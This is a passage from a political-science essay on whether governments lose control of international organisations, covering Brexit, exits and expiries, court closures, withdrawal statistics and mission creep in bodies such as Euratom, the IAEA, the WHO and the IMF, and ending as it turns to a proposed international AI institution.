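Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025) give the highest of the main estimates in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, which combines national economic data with a survey of British firms. In their revised figures from June 2026, they estimate that by the end of 2025 Brexit had reduced Britain's GDP by 6 to 8 percent, investment by 12 to 13 percent, and employment and productivity by 3 to 4 percent each. For comparison, Britain's net payments to the Union's budget had been around half a percent of GDP.

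Springford and Spisak (2026), in *The costs of separation*, compare this with the forecast by Britain's official budget watchdog that productivity will be about 4 percent lower in the long run. They estimate that exports to the Union are 12 percent lower than if Britain had stayed, and imports 16 percent lower. They find that most of the lost trade comes from leaving the single market, where firms could sell across borders under common rules, rather than the customs union.

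All these figures depend on a guess about how Britain would have done inside the Union during a pandemic and an energy crisis. Jessop argues in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’* that the 6 to 8 percent estimate is almost entirely wrong, though he accepts that it would be odd to deny any harm. The Institute for Government points out that even half of an 8 percent loss would be serious. The evidence probably supports a range of 4 to 8 percent, with more doubt about the upper end.

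It is harder to say how much of this loss comes from switching costs, the kind Pierson had in mind. A firm pays once to redesign its supply chain and learn the new customs forms, and only this expense is a switching cost. The firm also loses, every year, the advantage of selling freely to a large neighbouring market. An intergovernmentalist would call that advantage a benefit of cooperation, and it would have given governments a reason to stay even if nobody had adapted to the institution.

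Bloom and colleagues find that the loss accumulated steadily, and Axios' *The cost of Brexit, 10 years later* (2026) reports that the gap in investment widened over the full decade. This points towards lost benefits, because a loss made up mostly of switching costs should have peaked and then shrunk as firms adjusted. But Bloom and colleagues also attribute much of the damage to uncertainty and to the time managers spent on a long departure, which are switching costs. Pierson could also reply that access to the market was worth so much only because firms had spent forty years building their businesses around it. The estimates therefore set an upper limit on the switching costs without measuring them separately.

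Brexit refutes Pierson's prediction, since a member state considered leaving and then left, but it does less to undermine his reasoning. He expected the cost of leaving to deter governments and the organised groups that lobby them, and in 2016 the British government and the main business lobby both campaigned to stay. A referendum gave the decision to voters, most of whom did not run businesses that would have to reorganise production. Voters had heard forecasts of the economic cost that, according to Bloom and colleagues, proved fairly accurate for the first several years, but many did not believe them or cared more about sovereignty and immigration.

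Britain could also leave more easily than most members because it had its own currency and border controls. Greece faced a harder choice in July 2015, when 61 percent of its voters rejected its creditors' terms. Within days the government accepted terms at least as harsh, because the alternative was probably to leave the euro. Together, the two cases suggest that leaving is much harder for countries that have adapted more to membership, as Pierson's argument implies, and that this difficulty makes exit rare but not impossible.

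### What Britain kept and what it has rebuilt

In 2018 Parliament copied nearly all the European law that applied in Britain into domestic law, so that leaving the European Union would not create thousands of gaps. Four years later the government tried to reverse the default with a bill under which most of this law would expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep it. But officials kept discovering more rules, and firms and unions complained that they could not tell which ones would still apply. In May 2023 the government gave up automatic expiry. It repealed just under 600 of the nearly 5,000 measures, and many of those it repealed were already obsolete.

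The government had also planned to replace the European safety mark on manufactured goods with a British one. Firms did not want to certify the same product twice, and in 2023 ministers decided to keep accepting the European mark indefinitely for many products. Northern Ireland still applies European rules on goods, with the Court of Justice as their final interpreter, because both sides wanted to avoid a hard border with Ireland. Springford and Spisak conclude that Britain has accepted disadvantages in return for a regulatory freedom it has often chosen not to use.

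Britain has since agreed to give up some of that freedom. On 20 November 2026, Britain and the Union concluded agreements on food and farm standards, on linking their emissions trading schemes, and on a youth exchange scheme (House of Commons Library, *UK–EU summit agreements 2026*, 2026). The first two require Britain to keep its rules in line with European ones as they change (Fella, *UK–EU SPS and ETS agreements*, 2026). The government has prepared a bill to put the agreements into domestic law (Cabinet Office, *‘Cutting Costs’ (European Partnership) Bill*, 2026). Most of the package should apply from 2028 (EconoTimes, *EU and UK Conclude Brexit Package on Food, Carbon and Youth Mobility*, 2026).

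In *The 'Goldilocks' reset of UK/EU relations*, Peers (2026) observes that these and related deals reverse every main feature of the original settlement to a modest extent. They bring back alignment with European law, easier movement for some people, payments into the Union's budget and a possible role for the Court of Justice. Moravcsik predicted in 2018 that Britain would leave formally but stay close to existing policies. That prediction looked wrong when the government chose a distant relationship in 2020, but it looks better now.

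Sunk costs do not explain all of this. Norway has never been a member, yet it applies most single market law because it wants to sell to the Union. Any country next to such a large market has reasons to copy its rules. The abandoned expiry date is stronger evidence for Pierson's argument, because in that case a government wanted to remove European law and had the votes to do it, but was deterred by how much people relied on that law.

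### What happens to those who stay

Leaving the EU gave British ministers back the power to change British law, but it gave no one more control over the Commission or the Court, and it may have left the remaining sceptics with less.

When the government that most wants to restrain the agent leaves, it frees itself but removes a vote for restraint, as Tsebelis and Garrett's model of seven governments shows. The governments are numbered from 1, which wants the least integration, to 7, which wants the most. When five of the seven votes are enough to correct the agent, it can move policy no further than 5. If government 1 leaves, a five-sevenths majority of the remaining six still takes five votes, which would have to come from governments 2 to 6, so the agent can move policy to 6. Under unanimity, the exit doesn't help the remaining governments either, because government 7 can still block any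 correction.

Something like this may have happened in July 2020, less than six months after Britain left, when the remaining governments agreed unanimously to borrow up to €750 billion together to fund their recovery from the pandemic. A British government would probably have refused. Britain does not have to repay the debt, but it could not stop the Commission from gaining a large new financial role.

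Leaving an institution therefore frees a state from its rules but does not give governments back control of it. This matters most to governments that object to the institution's wider effects as well as its demands on them. A state that leaves a fisheries commission can fish as it likes, but it loses its say over how much other states catch.

### Letting an institution expire

The European Coal and Steel Community is the best-known institution with an end date. Its six founders limited its treaty to fifty years from July 1952. Five years later the same governments signed the Treaty of Rome with no end date. Few founders of other organisations have set one. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Of the 218 that had ceased to exist by 2015, only four ended because their treaties expired.

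Some of the Coal and Steel Community's powers disappeared when its treaty expired on 23 July 2002, instead of passing to its successor. One was the power to impose a levy on coal and steel companies, which had let the Community finance itself without asking governments for money each year. Another was the power to set compulsory production quotas, which the Commission had used during the steel crisis of the 1980s.

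Most of the other tasks continued. The Commission, which had absorbed the Community's executive in 1967, kept policing cartels, mergers and subsidies in both industries under the European Community's general rules. The governments transferred the remaining assets, worth about €1.6 billion, to the European Community and used the income for research on coal and steel.

In principle, the end date gave each government a veto over renewal, which it could have used to demand changes. But governments had little reason to do so, because a larger institution with a permanent mandate already covered the same industries. An expiry date returns powers to governments only if no other institution is ready to take them over. It also helps if the date comes early. By 2002, coal and steel were no longer central to European economies, and hardly anyone who had negotiated the original bargain was still in office.

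### Closing a court

The governments of southern Africa did take a power back. Their regional organisation, the Southern African Development Community, opened a tribunal in Windhoek in 2005. In 2008 the tribunal ruled that Zimbabwe had acted unlawfully by seizing land from Mike Campbell and 77 other white farmers without compensation or a court hearing. Zimbabwe refused to comply, and the tribunal reported this to the member states' leaders.

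The leaders sided with Zimbabwe. In 2010 they declined to renew the terms of several judges and ordered a review. The reviewer found that the tribunal had acted within its powers, but in 2011 the leaders again refused to appoint judges and stopped it from hearing cases. They later decided that any new tribunal should hear only disputes between states, so that no farmer could bring another case like Campbell's. The treaty they signed for this purpose in 2014 had not come into force ten years later.

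Southern African leaders, like European governments, needed broad agreement to act against their court, so the voting rule cannot explain why they succeeded. Two other conditions in the theory of lock-in can explain it. First, the leaders could stop the tribunal from working by doing nothing, because a court cannot continue after its judges' terms end unless governments appoint new ones. Second, hardly anyone had adapted to the tribunal, which had received only about twenty cases. It had no equivalent of the thousands of German importers and tax judges who had made it hard for the West German government to ignore the Court of Justice in the 1960s.

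The leaders were also unusually united, since a court that heard complaints from private citizens might rule against any of them next. South Africa's Constitutional Court held in 2018 that President Jacob Zuma had acted unlawfully in helping to close the tribunal. South Africa then withdrew its signature from the 2014 treaty, but that did not bring the tribunal back. By then the leaders of the other states could keep it closed by doing nothing, an advantage that usually belongs to an institution's supporters.

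### One member can stop a court from working

A single government achieved a similar result at the World Trade Organization. The organisation's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, should have seven members, three of whom sit on each case. Governments made its rulings very hard to block, since a ruling takes effect unless every member state, including the winner, rejects it. But they kept the ordinary diplomatic rule for appointments, which allows a single objection to block them.

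American governments of both parties had complained for years that the WTO's Appellate Body invented obligations that nobody had negotiated, especially limits on duties against unfairly cheap imports, but they could not get the rules changed. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked all appointments. By December 2019 only one judge remained, and the body could no longer hear appeals. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) lists the block among the ways the United States has disrupted organisations without leaving them.

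A government that loses a trade case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear appeals. The United States can therefore avoid binding judgments, but so can any government it might want to sue. Indonesia appealed in this way in 2022, after the European Union won a case against its ban on nickel exports. About 130 member states have repeatedly asked to restart appointments. In 2020, the European Union, China and several other members set up a substitute appeals process among themselves.

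These governments lost control to the United States rather than to judges. The block shows that an institution can depend on a procedure its designers paid little attention to. It also shows that obstruction is a crude tool, because Washington wanted judges who read the agreements more narrowly and could not get them by refusing to appoint any.

### Leaving, with twenty years still to run

Some treaties let states leave but delay most of the effect of leaving. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 lets foreign investors in energy projects take governments to arbitration. A state may leave with a year's notice, but investments in place when it leaves stay protected for another twenty years.

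Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016, but this did not protect it from a claim under the treaty the following year. Rockhopper, a British oil company, brought the claim because Italy had refused it permission to drill near the Adriatic coast. In 2022 arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million plus interest. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 on grounds that concerned one of the arbitrators.

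France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023, and the European Union left in 2025, mainly because they feared that fossil fuel companies would use it against climate policies. The treaty will still protect existing investments in France until December 2043. Governments deliberately bound themselves, in Majone's terms, for such a long period in 1994 because investors in power stations and pipelines need decades to recover their money and would not trust a promise that a new government could cancel in a year.

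Governments that leave together can, if they agree, try to cancel promises to each other's investors that would still bind a state leaving alone. In 2024 the Union and nearly all its members declared that the treaty's arbitration clause had never applied to claims by an investor from one member state against another. Arbitrators have not always accepted that position, and it does not cover investors from countries outside the Union, such as Japan or Switzerland.

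### How often states leave, and how often institutions die

These cases are famous because they are unusual. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They find no recent increase, and by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. About half of the states that leave eventually return.

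A threat to leave can still change an institution. In 2018 the United States said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services pay one another, because it thought the rates favoured Chinese exporters. The other members agreed to terms that lowered American costs, and the United States stayed. So a powerful government can sometimes get by threatening to leave what it could not get by voting, at least when the dispute is about money and the other members don't want to lose its business.

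They also find that states are no more likely to withdraw from organisations with strong enforcement than from those with weak enforcement, which seems to count against the idea that governments leave because they have lost control. Other researchers disagree, and the result may also reflect two opposite effects that cancel out. Members have more to resent in a powerful organisation, but they have usually adapted to it more, which makes leaving harder.

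Of the international organisations Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted, 218 (39 percent) have died, at an average age of 23 years. This is evidence against the view, held by many scholars who cite Pierson on lock-in, that international organisations are practically immortal. Organisations with a narrow purpose died more often than those with several broad functions, and regional ones more often than global ones.

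When an organisation dies, its powers do not always return to governments. In 61 of the 218 cases a successor took over some or all of the work, and another 40 organisations merged with others or were part of a larger body by the end, which together make up 46 percent of the deaths. Governments formally dissolved 58, and 48 stopped functioning after members stopped meeting or paying. Wars and the collapse of empires account for many of the deaths, so the total is weak evidence of how often governments deliberately closed an organisation they no longer controlled.

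Member withdrawals rarely cause international organisations to die. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2024) covers 532 organisations, of which 136 died without a successor. Only 7 percent of those deaths came after any member had withdrawn. The risk of death was about five times as high in the year after a founding member left, though the estimate is imprecise and the starting risk was below one percent.

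They also report that the departure of an economically powerful state seems to help an organisation survive, perhaps because it prompts reform or leaves the other members more united. The evidence for this is thin, because their data contain only 100 withdrawals by powerful states. At a yearly death rate of 0.7 percent, we would expect fewer than one organisation to die in the year after those withdrawals even if the withdrawals had no effect. It is safer to conclude that organisations usually outlive the departure of a powerful member.

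### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 of them belonging to the United Nations (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The number exaggerates the change, because von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the list includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs, such as those for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Many of the others are forums, funds or UN offices that have no member states, so withdrawal means that American officials stop attending or paying.

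The administration kept its seat in the organisations it controls most, including the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, and the World Bank, where it has the largest vote. An intergovernmentalist would expect this. It has continued to leave smaller bodies, including the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group in September. ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports that the administration accuses international organisations of exceeding their mandates, being inefficient or failing to adapt to American policies.

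Exit clauses have determined how soon the larger departures take effect. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 that it would leave the UN climate convention, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the withdrawal takes effect exactly a year later. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, for the third time on 31 December 2026, having returned after both earlier departures.

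The World Health Organization (WHO) has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid what it owed. The US Department of Health and Human Services declared on 22 January 2026 that the country had left (*United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*). But the United States had not paid its dues for 2024 and 2025, a debt of $278 million according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The WHO says the withdrawal is incomplete until the country pays.

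Argentina, which had made no such reservation, also announced that it was leaving. In May 2026 the organisation's assembly took note of the announcement and decided that no further action was desirable, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Sassmannshausen's *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) explains that the organisation treats departing states as inactive members, who can return without reapplying. It treated seven Soviet-bloc countries this way when they tried to leave in 1949 and 1950, and all of them later returned.

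Neither dispute forces a government to do anything, because the organisation cannot make an absent member pay or attend. In practice the United States is free, whatever its legal status. It had been expected to supply about a fifth of the organisation's operating budget, so its absence also does damage that the other members have to repair or accept. But those members now have more say over what the organisation does next. In May 2025, four months after President Trump announced the withdrawal, they adopted a binding agreement on preparing for pandemics. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that such a broad agreement would have been possible if the United States had still been taking part.

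## Do narrowly chartered institutions gain powers elsewhere?

The European Community is weak evidence about institutions with a single task, because its founders left its purpose open. In *A Theory of International Organization*, Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) argue that general-purpose organisations such as the Community rest on some sense of community among their members, who cannot predict which problems will arise and therefore keep the founding agreement vague. Task-specific organisations bring together whoever shares a particular problem, such as whaling or shipping on the Rhine, and their founding agreements define their purpose much more precisely. Since 1957 the Community has also had a clause that lets governments unanimously give it powers the treaty did not provide, if it needs them to reach its objectives.

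### A copy of the Court of Justice

The closest comparison is in South America. In 1969 Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru set out to build a common market on the European pattern, but without a court. They later concluded that their common rules suffered without one, and in 1984 the Andean governments established the Andean Tribunal of Justice, modelled on the European Court of Justice. In *Nature or Nurture?* (2010), Alter and Helfer compared roughly the first 25 years of each court.

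The Andean Tribunal of Justice and the European Court of Justice work under nearly identical rules. Both issue preliminary rulings, their judges serve six-year terms, and governments can amend their treaties only unanimously. The Andean governments knew how the Court of Justice had expanded European law, so they stopped private parties from bringing complaints against governments and told the tribunal not to examine the facts of cases referred by national judges. They relaxed both restrictions in 1996.

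The tribunal heard enough cases to have built up its power. It gave 1,338 preliminary rulings between 1984 and 2007, compared with 1,808 by the Court of Justice between 1960 and 1985. It also made 85 decisions on whether governments had complied with Andean law. In its first preliminary ruling, it cited the Court of Justice and declared that Andean law prevails over national law, but stressed that governments had already accepted this.

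After that, the Andean tribunal mostly deferred to governments. In 1990 it heard a case very like *Van Gend en Loos*. An aluminium company argued that the Andean treaty barred Colombia from raising a tariff. The governments had meanwhile adopted a list of products exempt from free trade, and the tribunal held that they could treat listed products as they liked. When the dispute came back, the tribunal left national judges to decide whether aluminium was on the list.

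Intellectual property was the exception. It accounted for all but 35 of the tribunal's 1,338 preliminary rulings, and in these cases the tribunal was sometimes bold. In 1996, for example, it ruled against a patent agreement between Ecuador and the United States, although an Andean law seemed to let governments strengthen patent rights by treaty.

Alter and Helfer attribute the difference to who supported each court. In Europe, associations of lawyers, judges and officials who favoured integration looked for test cases, encouraged the judges and defended their rulings. At a meeting in 1964, the German scholar Hans Peter Ipsen argued that the Court should base the supremacy of European law on the Treaty of Rome itself, and its judgment in *Costa* soon afterwards closely followed his argument. In more than forty interviews in the Andes, Alter and Helfer found a few such enthusiasts but no movement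 connecting them. The only organised support came from national patent and trademark agencies, which wanted the tribunal's help in disputes with foreign firms and their own governments.

Alter and Helfer considered several other explanations. Andean governments did not choose more timid judges than European governments did, or threaten them more. Trade is harder to rule out. In 1958 about a quarter of French, Italian and German trade was with other member states, while trade among the Andean countries rose from 3 percent of their total to a peak of about 10 percent in 2002. They doubt that this matters much, because European governments in the 1960s were not very committed to integration either. But more trade gives more firms a reason to sue and more lawyers a reason to specialise, so it may help explain why the Court of Justice had so many supporters.

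The Andean case counts against Pierson's assumption that agents always seek more power. It also shows that unanimity rules alone do not produce a lasting gap in control. It is weaker evidence about narrow charters, because the Andean treaty also aimed at a common market.

### The same judges under a narrower treaty

The Court of Justice lets us compare broad and narrow treaties, because for fifty years it also applied the narrow Coal and Steel treaty. Alter (2009), in *The European Court's Political Power Across Time and Space*, finds that the Court was timid and ineffective in coal and steel for almost all of that time, including the years when it announced direct effect and supremacy under the broader Treaty of Rome. Yet the Coal and Steel Community had the strongest enforcement powers of any international body of its time.

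Cartels, subsidies and manipulated freight rates kept national steel markets apart, and governments, firms and unions all preferred this to real competition. The judges often avoided the issue by deciding cases on technical grounds. Alter blames the lack of social support for the rules, as in the Andes, not the treaty's narrowness. But the two may be connected, because a treaty about two industries gives few people outside them a reason to go to court, and the lawyers who wanted a united Europe had a more promising treaty to work with.

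### Three kinds of mission creep

People who worry that a narrow institution will outgrow its charter often speak of "mission creep". The phrase can mean three things that do not always happen together: the institution takes on more tasks, it gains more authority over states, or states become less able to reverse either change.

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) describes one example, the International Maritime Organization, which governments set up in 1958 to make shipping safer. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled its oil in 1967, governments also made it responsible for standards to protect the sea. Since 1972 they have used a procedure that binds a state to a new rule unless it objects within a set time. This gave the organisation's decisions more authority, but any government can still refuse a rule by objecting. The staff of about 300 mainly provide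 secretarial support to committees of national officials.

### Euratom

In 1957, the six founders of the Economic Community signed the Treaty of Rome and, on the same day, a second treaty creating Euratom, a community for developing nuclear energy. On paper, the Euratom treaty went further than the Treaty of Rome. Euratom would own the most sensitive nuclear materials, and its Supply Agency would have the sole right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel. In practice, governments ran their own nuclear programmes, and the agency mostly approved contracts that others had negotiated.

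The treaty required the Council to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years. The Council did neither, and France, which treated the rules as expired, bought fuel without the agency. In 1971 the Court of Justice held that the old rules remained in force until the Council adopted new ones. The treaty was unclear about what would happen if the Council did not act, and this allowed the agency to keep its legal monopoly, although it did little to make the monopoly effective.

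Euratom's authority later also extended to reactor safety. The treaty provides for standards to protect people from radiation but gives no explicit power over the design or operation of reactors, which governments regarded as a national matter. In 2002 the Court held that protection from radiation could not sensibly be separated from the safety of its source. This was conversion, since an old rule gained a new use without a change to the treaty. The Commission quickly proposed binding safety rules, but enough governments objected to block them. The Council adopted a milder directive in 2009 and strengthened it in 2014, after the Fukushima accident.

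So the judges allowed Euratom to act in this field, and governments decided how far it would. Governments can amend the directive by qualified majority if the Commission proposes it, but they could remove the underlying power only by unanimously changing the treaty. In 2007 Germany, Austria and three other states called for a conference to update the Euratom treaty, but the other governments did not take up the idea. But the Court did not always read the treaty broadly. In 2005 it rejected the Commission's view that Euratom's rules covered a British military reactor.

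The Euratom Treaty has its own clause for unforeseen powers, much like the Economic Community's. A treaty limited to one industry can therefore still allow new powers within that industry.

### The nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency, also founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Most of its authority to inspect came from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. For two decades inspectors mainly checked the material that governments had declared.

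After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a research centre they had visited regularly. The agency's board, on which 35 governments sit, first made more use of powers it thought it already had, reaffirming in 1992 that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites. North Korea refused such a request in 1993.

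The board accepted that broader access and more information from governments would require new legal authority. In 1997 it approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which binds only the states that accept it. More than 140 have done so, but those that haven't include states where broader access would be especially useful. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021 without ratifying it, and stopped both times as its disputes with other governments worsened. A state that has ratified the protocol cannot drop it as easily unless it leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

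The agency's authority therefore grew considerably, but governments agreed on the change together, and each then chose whether to accept it. No majority could make a state admit inspectors under the protocol, although Hooghe and colleagues note that two-thirds majorities of the agency's governing bodies can suspend a member, which is unusual.

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency a new role in warning neighbouring countries about nuclear emergencies and arranging help. The agency also publishes safety standards for reactors, but most governments are free to ignore them.

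### The World Health Organization

The political scientist Tine Hanrieder has applied historical institutionalism to the World Health Organization (WHO), and she describes a headquarters that has trouble controlling its regional organisations. When governments founded the WHO after the Second World War, the Americas already had a health bureau, dating from 1902, that resisted being dissolved. The founders compromised by creating regional organisations whose member governments effectively choose their own directors. Later leaders in Geneva tried to bring the regions under central direction, but they needed the regions' cooperation and had to make concessions to get it, so path dependence kept the centre weak.

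The WHO's headquarters nevertheless gained authority in emergencies. By the 1990s the organisation's binding regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and it relied on governments to report outbreaks. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, used unofficial reports, publicly criticised China and advised travellers to avoid places including Toronto, although no rule clearly allowed her to do so. Canada protested, and the WHO withdrew the advice about Toronto within a week.

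Two years later governments wrote much of this practice into new regulations. The WHO's director-general may now declare an international emergency and act on information from sources other than governments. The WHO seems to have acted first and obtained permission afterwards, but governments could have refused, and they kept its recommendations non-binding. As in shipping, new health regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected the latest amendments in July 2025.

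Governments have also taken a task away from the WHO. Johnson recounts in *The Making of Global Governance* that the WHO was the first international organisation to deal with AIDS, and that five others, including the World Bank, then started their own programmes. In the early 1990s the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands grew tired of dealing with several programmes and demanded a single agency. But only the staff of the six organisations knew enough about the epidemic to design one, so governments had to let them lead. The staff gave the new body, UNAIDS, more protection from governments than their own organisations had. National governments did not get the task back when the WHO lost its leading role.

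### The Monetary Fund's loan conditions

Some 700 government representatives designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The Fund was to oversee fixed exchange rates and lend to countries that were short of foreign currency. Fixed rates between the main currencies collapsed in the early 1970s, and the Fund lost its central task but kept its staff, money and members.

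The Fund went on lending, and its conditions became broader. Early loans mostly required a government to limit its borrowing and the growth of credit. From the 1980s the Fund also asked for structural changes such as privatisation, freer trade and new banking laws. By its own count, a typical programme in 1987 contained about two structural conditions per year, and a decade later about fourteen. During the Asian financial crisis, for example, Indonesia had to promise to break up a monopoly in cloves.

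Researchers disagree about who wanted the International Monetary Fund to expand its loan conditions. Roland Vaubel emphasised the staff's interest in larger programmes, while Randall Stone emphasised informal pressure from the United States. The staff drafted the conditions, but an executive board approved every loan, and its votes depend largely on how much money each country contributes. The board could therefore change the policy on conditions without amending the Fund's treaty. In 2002 it told the staff to limit conditions to those a programme needed, and in 2009 it stopped making loan payments depend formally on structural conditions, although programmes still contained them.

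A government that needed the money had much less choice. It could refuse the loan, or repay it early, as Thailand, Brazil and Argentina did in the 2000s. Whether governments lost control of the Fund therefore depends on which governments one means. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, argues that staff selectively expand an organisation's work into areas its most powerful member cares about, because they want that member's resources and recognition. If this is right, an organisation can move far beyond its original task while still responding to the government best able to stop it.

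### Authority across many organisations

Hooghe and colleagues scored the formal authority of 76 international organisations for every year from 1950 to 2010. They score delegation by how much say independent bodies, such as secretariats and courts, have in decisions, and pooling by how far governments bind themselves to collective decisions, especially by majority vote. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

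Among the 51 organisations that existed throughout 1975–2010, average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. Most of the increase came after 1992. An organisation would raise its delegation score by about as much as the average rise in delegation if it replaced occasional arbitration between states with a permanent court that private parties could use.

Organisations varied widely around these averages. Over the whole period from 1950, delegation changed in 49 of the 76 organisations and increased in 44 of those. Pooling increased in 37, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 27. Organisations with a lot of delegation were hardly more likely to see it change than those with little, and Hooghe and colleagues conclude that delegation does not appear to "feed on itself". This counts against the expectation that early powers generate later ones. It does not affect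 Pierson's explanation of why existing powers last, and he would expect the small number of declines in delegation.

These scores mostly follow written rules, which governments usually have to approve. A higher score therefore shows that governments gave an institution more authority, perhaps willingly. The scores also omit informal gains, such as Brundtland's travel advice in 2003. *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) extends the data to 2019, but the scores may still miss moves that leave the written rules unchanged, such as the American block on appointments at the World Trade Organization.

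Hooghe and Marks (2014) report that governments tend to delegate more authority to general-purpose organisations and pool more in task-specific ones. UNESCO and the International Civil Aviation Organization have abolished the national veto in all six types of decision that the dataset covers. A government in such a body is more likely to lose a vote to other governments than to find that an independent court has changed its obligations. Under Tsebelis and Garrett's model, majority voting should also make it easier for governments to correct the staff.

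*The International Authority Database*, which presents a second dataset covering 34 organisations from 1920 to 2013, similarly concludes that states remain largely in control of most organisations and that powers to monitor and enforce are relatively weak. The European Community is very unusual by comparison.

### Staff who design new organisations

An organisation with a narrow charter can also extend its influence by helping to create new ones. Johnson examined a random sample of 180 international organisations and found that staff of existing organisations had helped design 65 percent of them. Governments alone designed all those in the sample created before 1945, but staff have helped design more than half of those created in every decade since the 1950s.

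Johnson argues that international staff who help design new organisations protect them from governments. They may arrange funding that does not come from states, make oversight meetings less frequent, weaken national vetoes or give seats to people who do not represent governments. Johnson calls this insulation, and points out that protection meant for one task also covers anything else the organisation decides to do. *Are states losing control to IOs?*, Busby's (2015) review of her book, cites one of her larger estimates. When international staff design an organisation with little or no input from states, the chance that governments hold oversight meetings at least once a year falls by 46 percentage points.

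The origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change show how staff can bring about a new international body against the wishes of powerful governments. In 1985 officials at the UN Environment Programme wanted an international body on climate change, which the United States, the Soviet Union and many others opposed. Together with the World Meteorological Organization, they set up an outspoken advisory group without asking governments. Having no international body was no longer an option, and by 1987 the Reagan administration preferred to propose a panel over which it would have some influence.

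The two parent organisations pay part of the panel's costs, so the US government cannot control it simply by withholding money. In 2002 the Bush administration successfully campaigned to replace the panel's American chair with an Indian economist, who promptly criticised American environmental policy.

Johnson's 65 percent figure calls for some caution, because taking part can mean anything from supplying information to creating the organisation almost single-handedly. Governments also do not always resist. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, a 2012 paper, finds that they sometimes give staff wide discretion over the design of a new organisation, even when the staff openly disagree with them.

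Busby thinks that "losing control" is too strong. Governments can still withhold money from an organisation, turn to other organisations or replace its leaders. He notes that the climate panel only gives advice. In one comparison of nine environmental bureaucracies, the secretariat of the UN climate convention, which serves the meetings where governments negotiate commitments, had the least freedom. The Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, gave civil society and business seats on its board, but its main donors still forced a change of management after audits in 2011 found that some recipients had diverted money.

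Johnson herself expects staff to have little influence over matters of national security, or when a capable and united group of states designs the institution. In the 1980s, a few wealthy democracies created the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. They had essentially no help from international officials and kept the institution under very tight control.

### When each kind of growth occurred

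The four single-purpose bodies all gained something, but by different routes.

| Body | What grew | Who decided | How governments could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Authority over reactor safety | The Court, then the Council | A qualified majority for the directive, unanimity for the power |
| Atomic Energy Agency | Access for inspectors, work on safety | The board, then each state | Each state could refuse the protocol |
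| World Health Organization | Powers in emergencies | The director-general, then governments | Each state could reject new regulations |
| Monetary Fund | Conditions on loans | The staff and the executive board | A vote of the board |

Organisations gained new tasks most easily. These usually followed a disaster close to an organisation's existing work, such as an oil spill or a reactor accident, when its staff already understood the problem. The Fund, however, found new work because its old work had disappeared. None of the charters prevented this, and governments had little reason to object while the new tasks were mainly advice and technical help.

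Governments gave the nuclear inspectors and the WHO greater authority over states only after emergencies had exposed the weakness of the old rules, and in both cases a reluctant state could stay out. The Fund had authority over governments that needed its money. Only Euratom gained authority over its members through a court ruling, and it shared that court with an institution whose much broader treaty had already made the judges powerful.

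Governments found it hardest to reverse a change when it bound all of them and any one of them could block its reversal, as with Euratom's power over reactor safety. Where states accepted new obligations separately, or a board could change the policy by majority vote, no unanimity requirement protected the institution. Even so, a formal right to refuse might be of little use to a government that needed a loan or would be punished by other states for refusing.

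Four organisations are too few to show how often any of this happens. Two of them deal with nuclear energy, all four were founded between 1944 and 1957, and all became important enough for scholars to study. The sample omits narrow bodies that kept to their one job or closed early. A fairer test would take every single-purpose organisation founded in a given period, record its tasks, authority and rules for reversal at the start, and follow them all, including the failures. The datasets on authority cover part of this, but they cannot show whether governments wanted the changes or tried to undo them.

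## What the accounts imply for an international AI institution with a narrow charter

Governments have not yet given an international body authority over the development of AI, but several groups have drafted charters for one. We can use these drafts to examine, before anyone signs, how governments might lose control of the body and whether they could regain it. The drafters argue mostly from arms control treaties and from Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. They do not use Pierson's theory, so applying it to their drafts requires inference, except where one of them makes the same point.

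### Three drafts and a call

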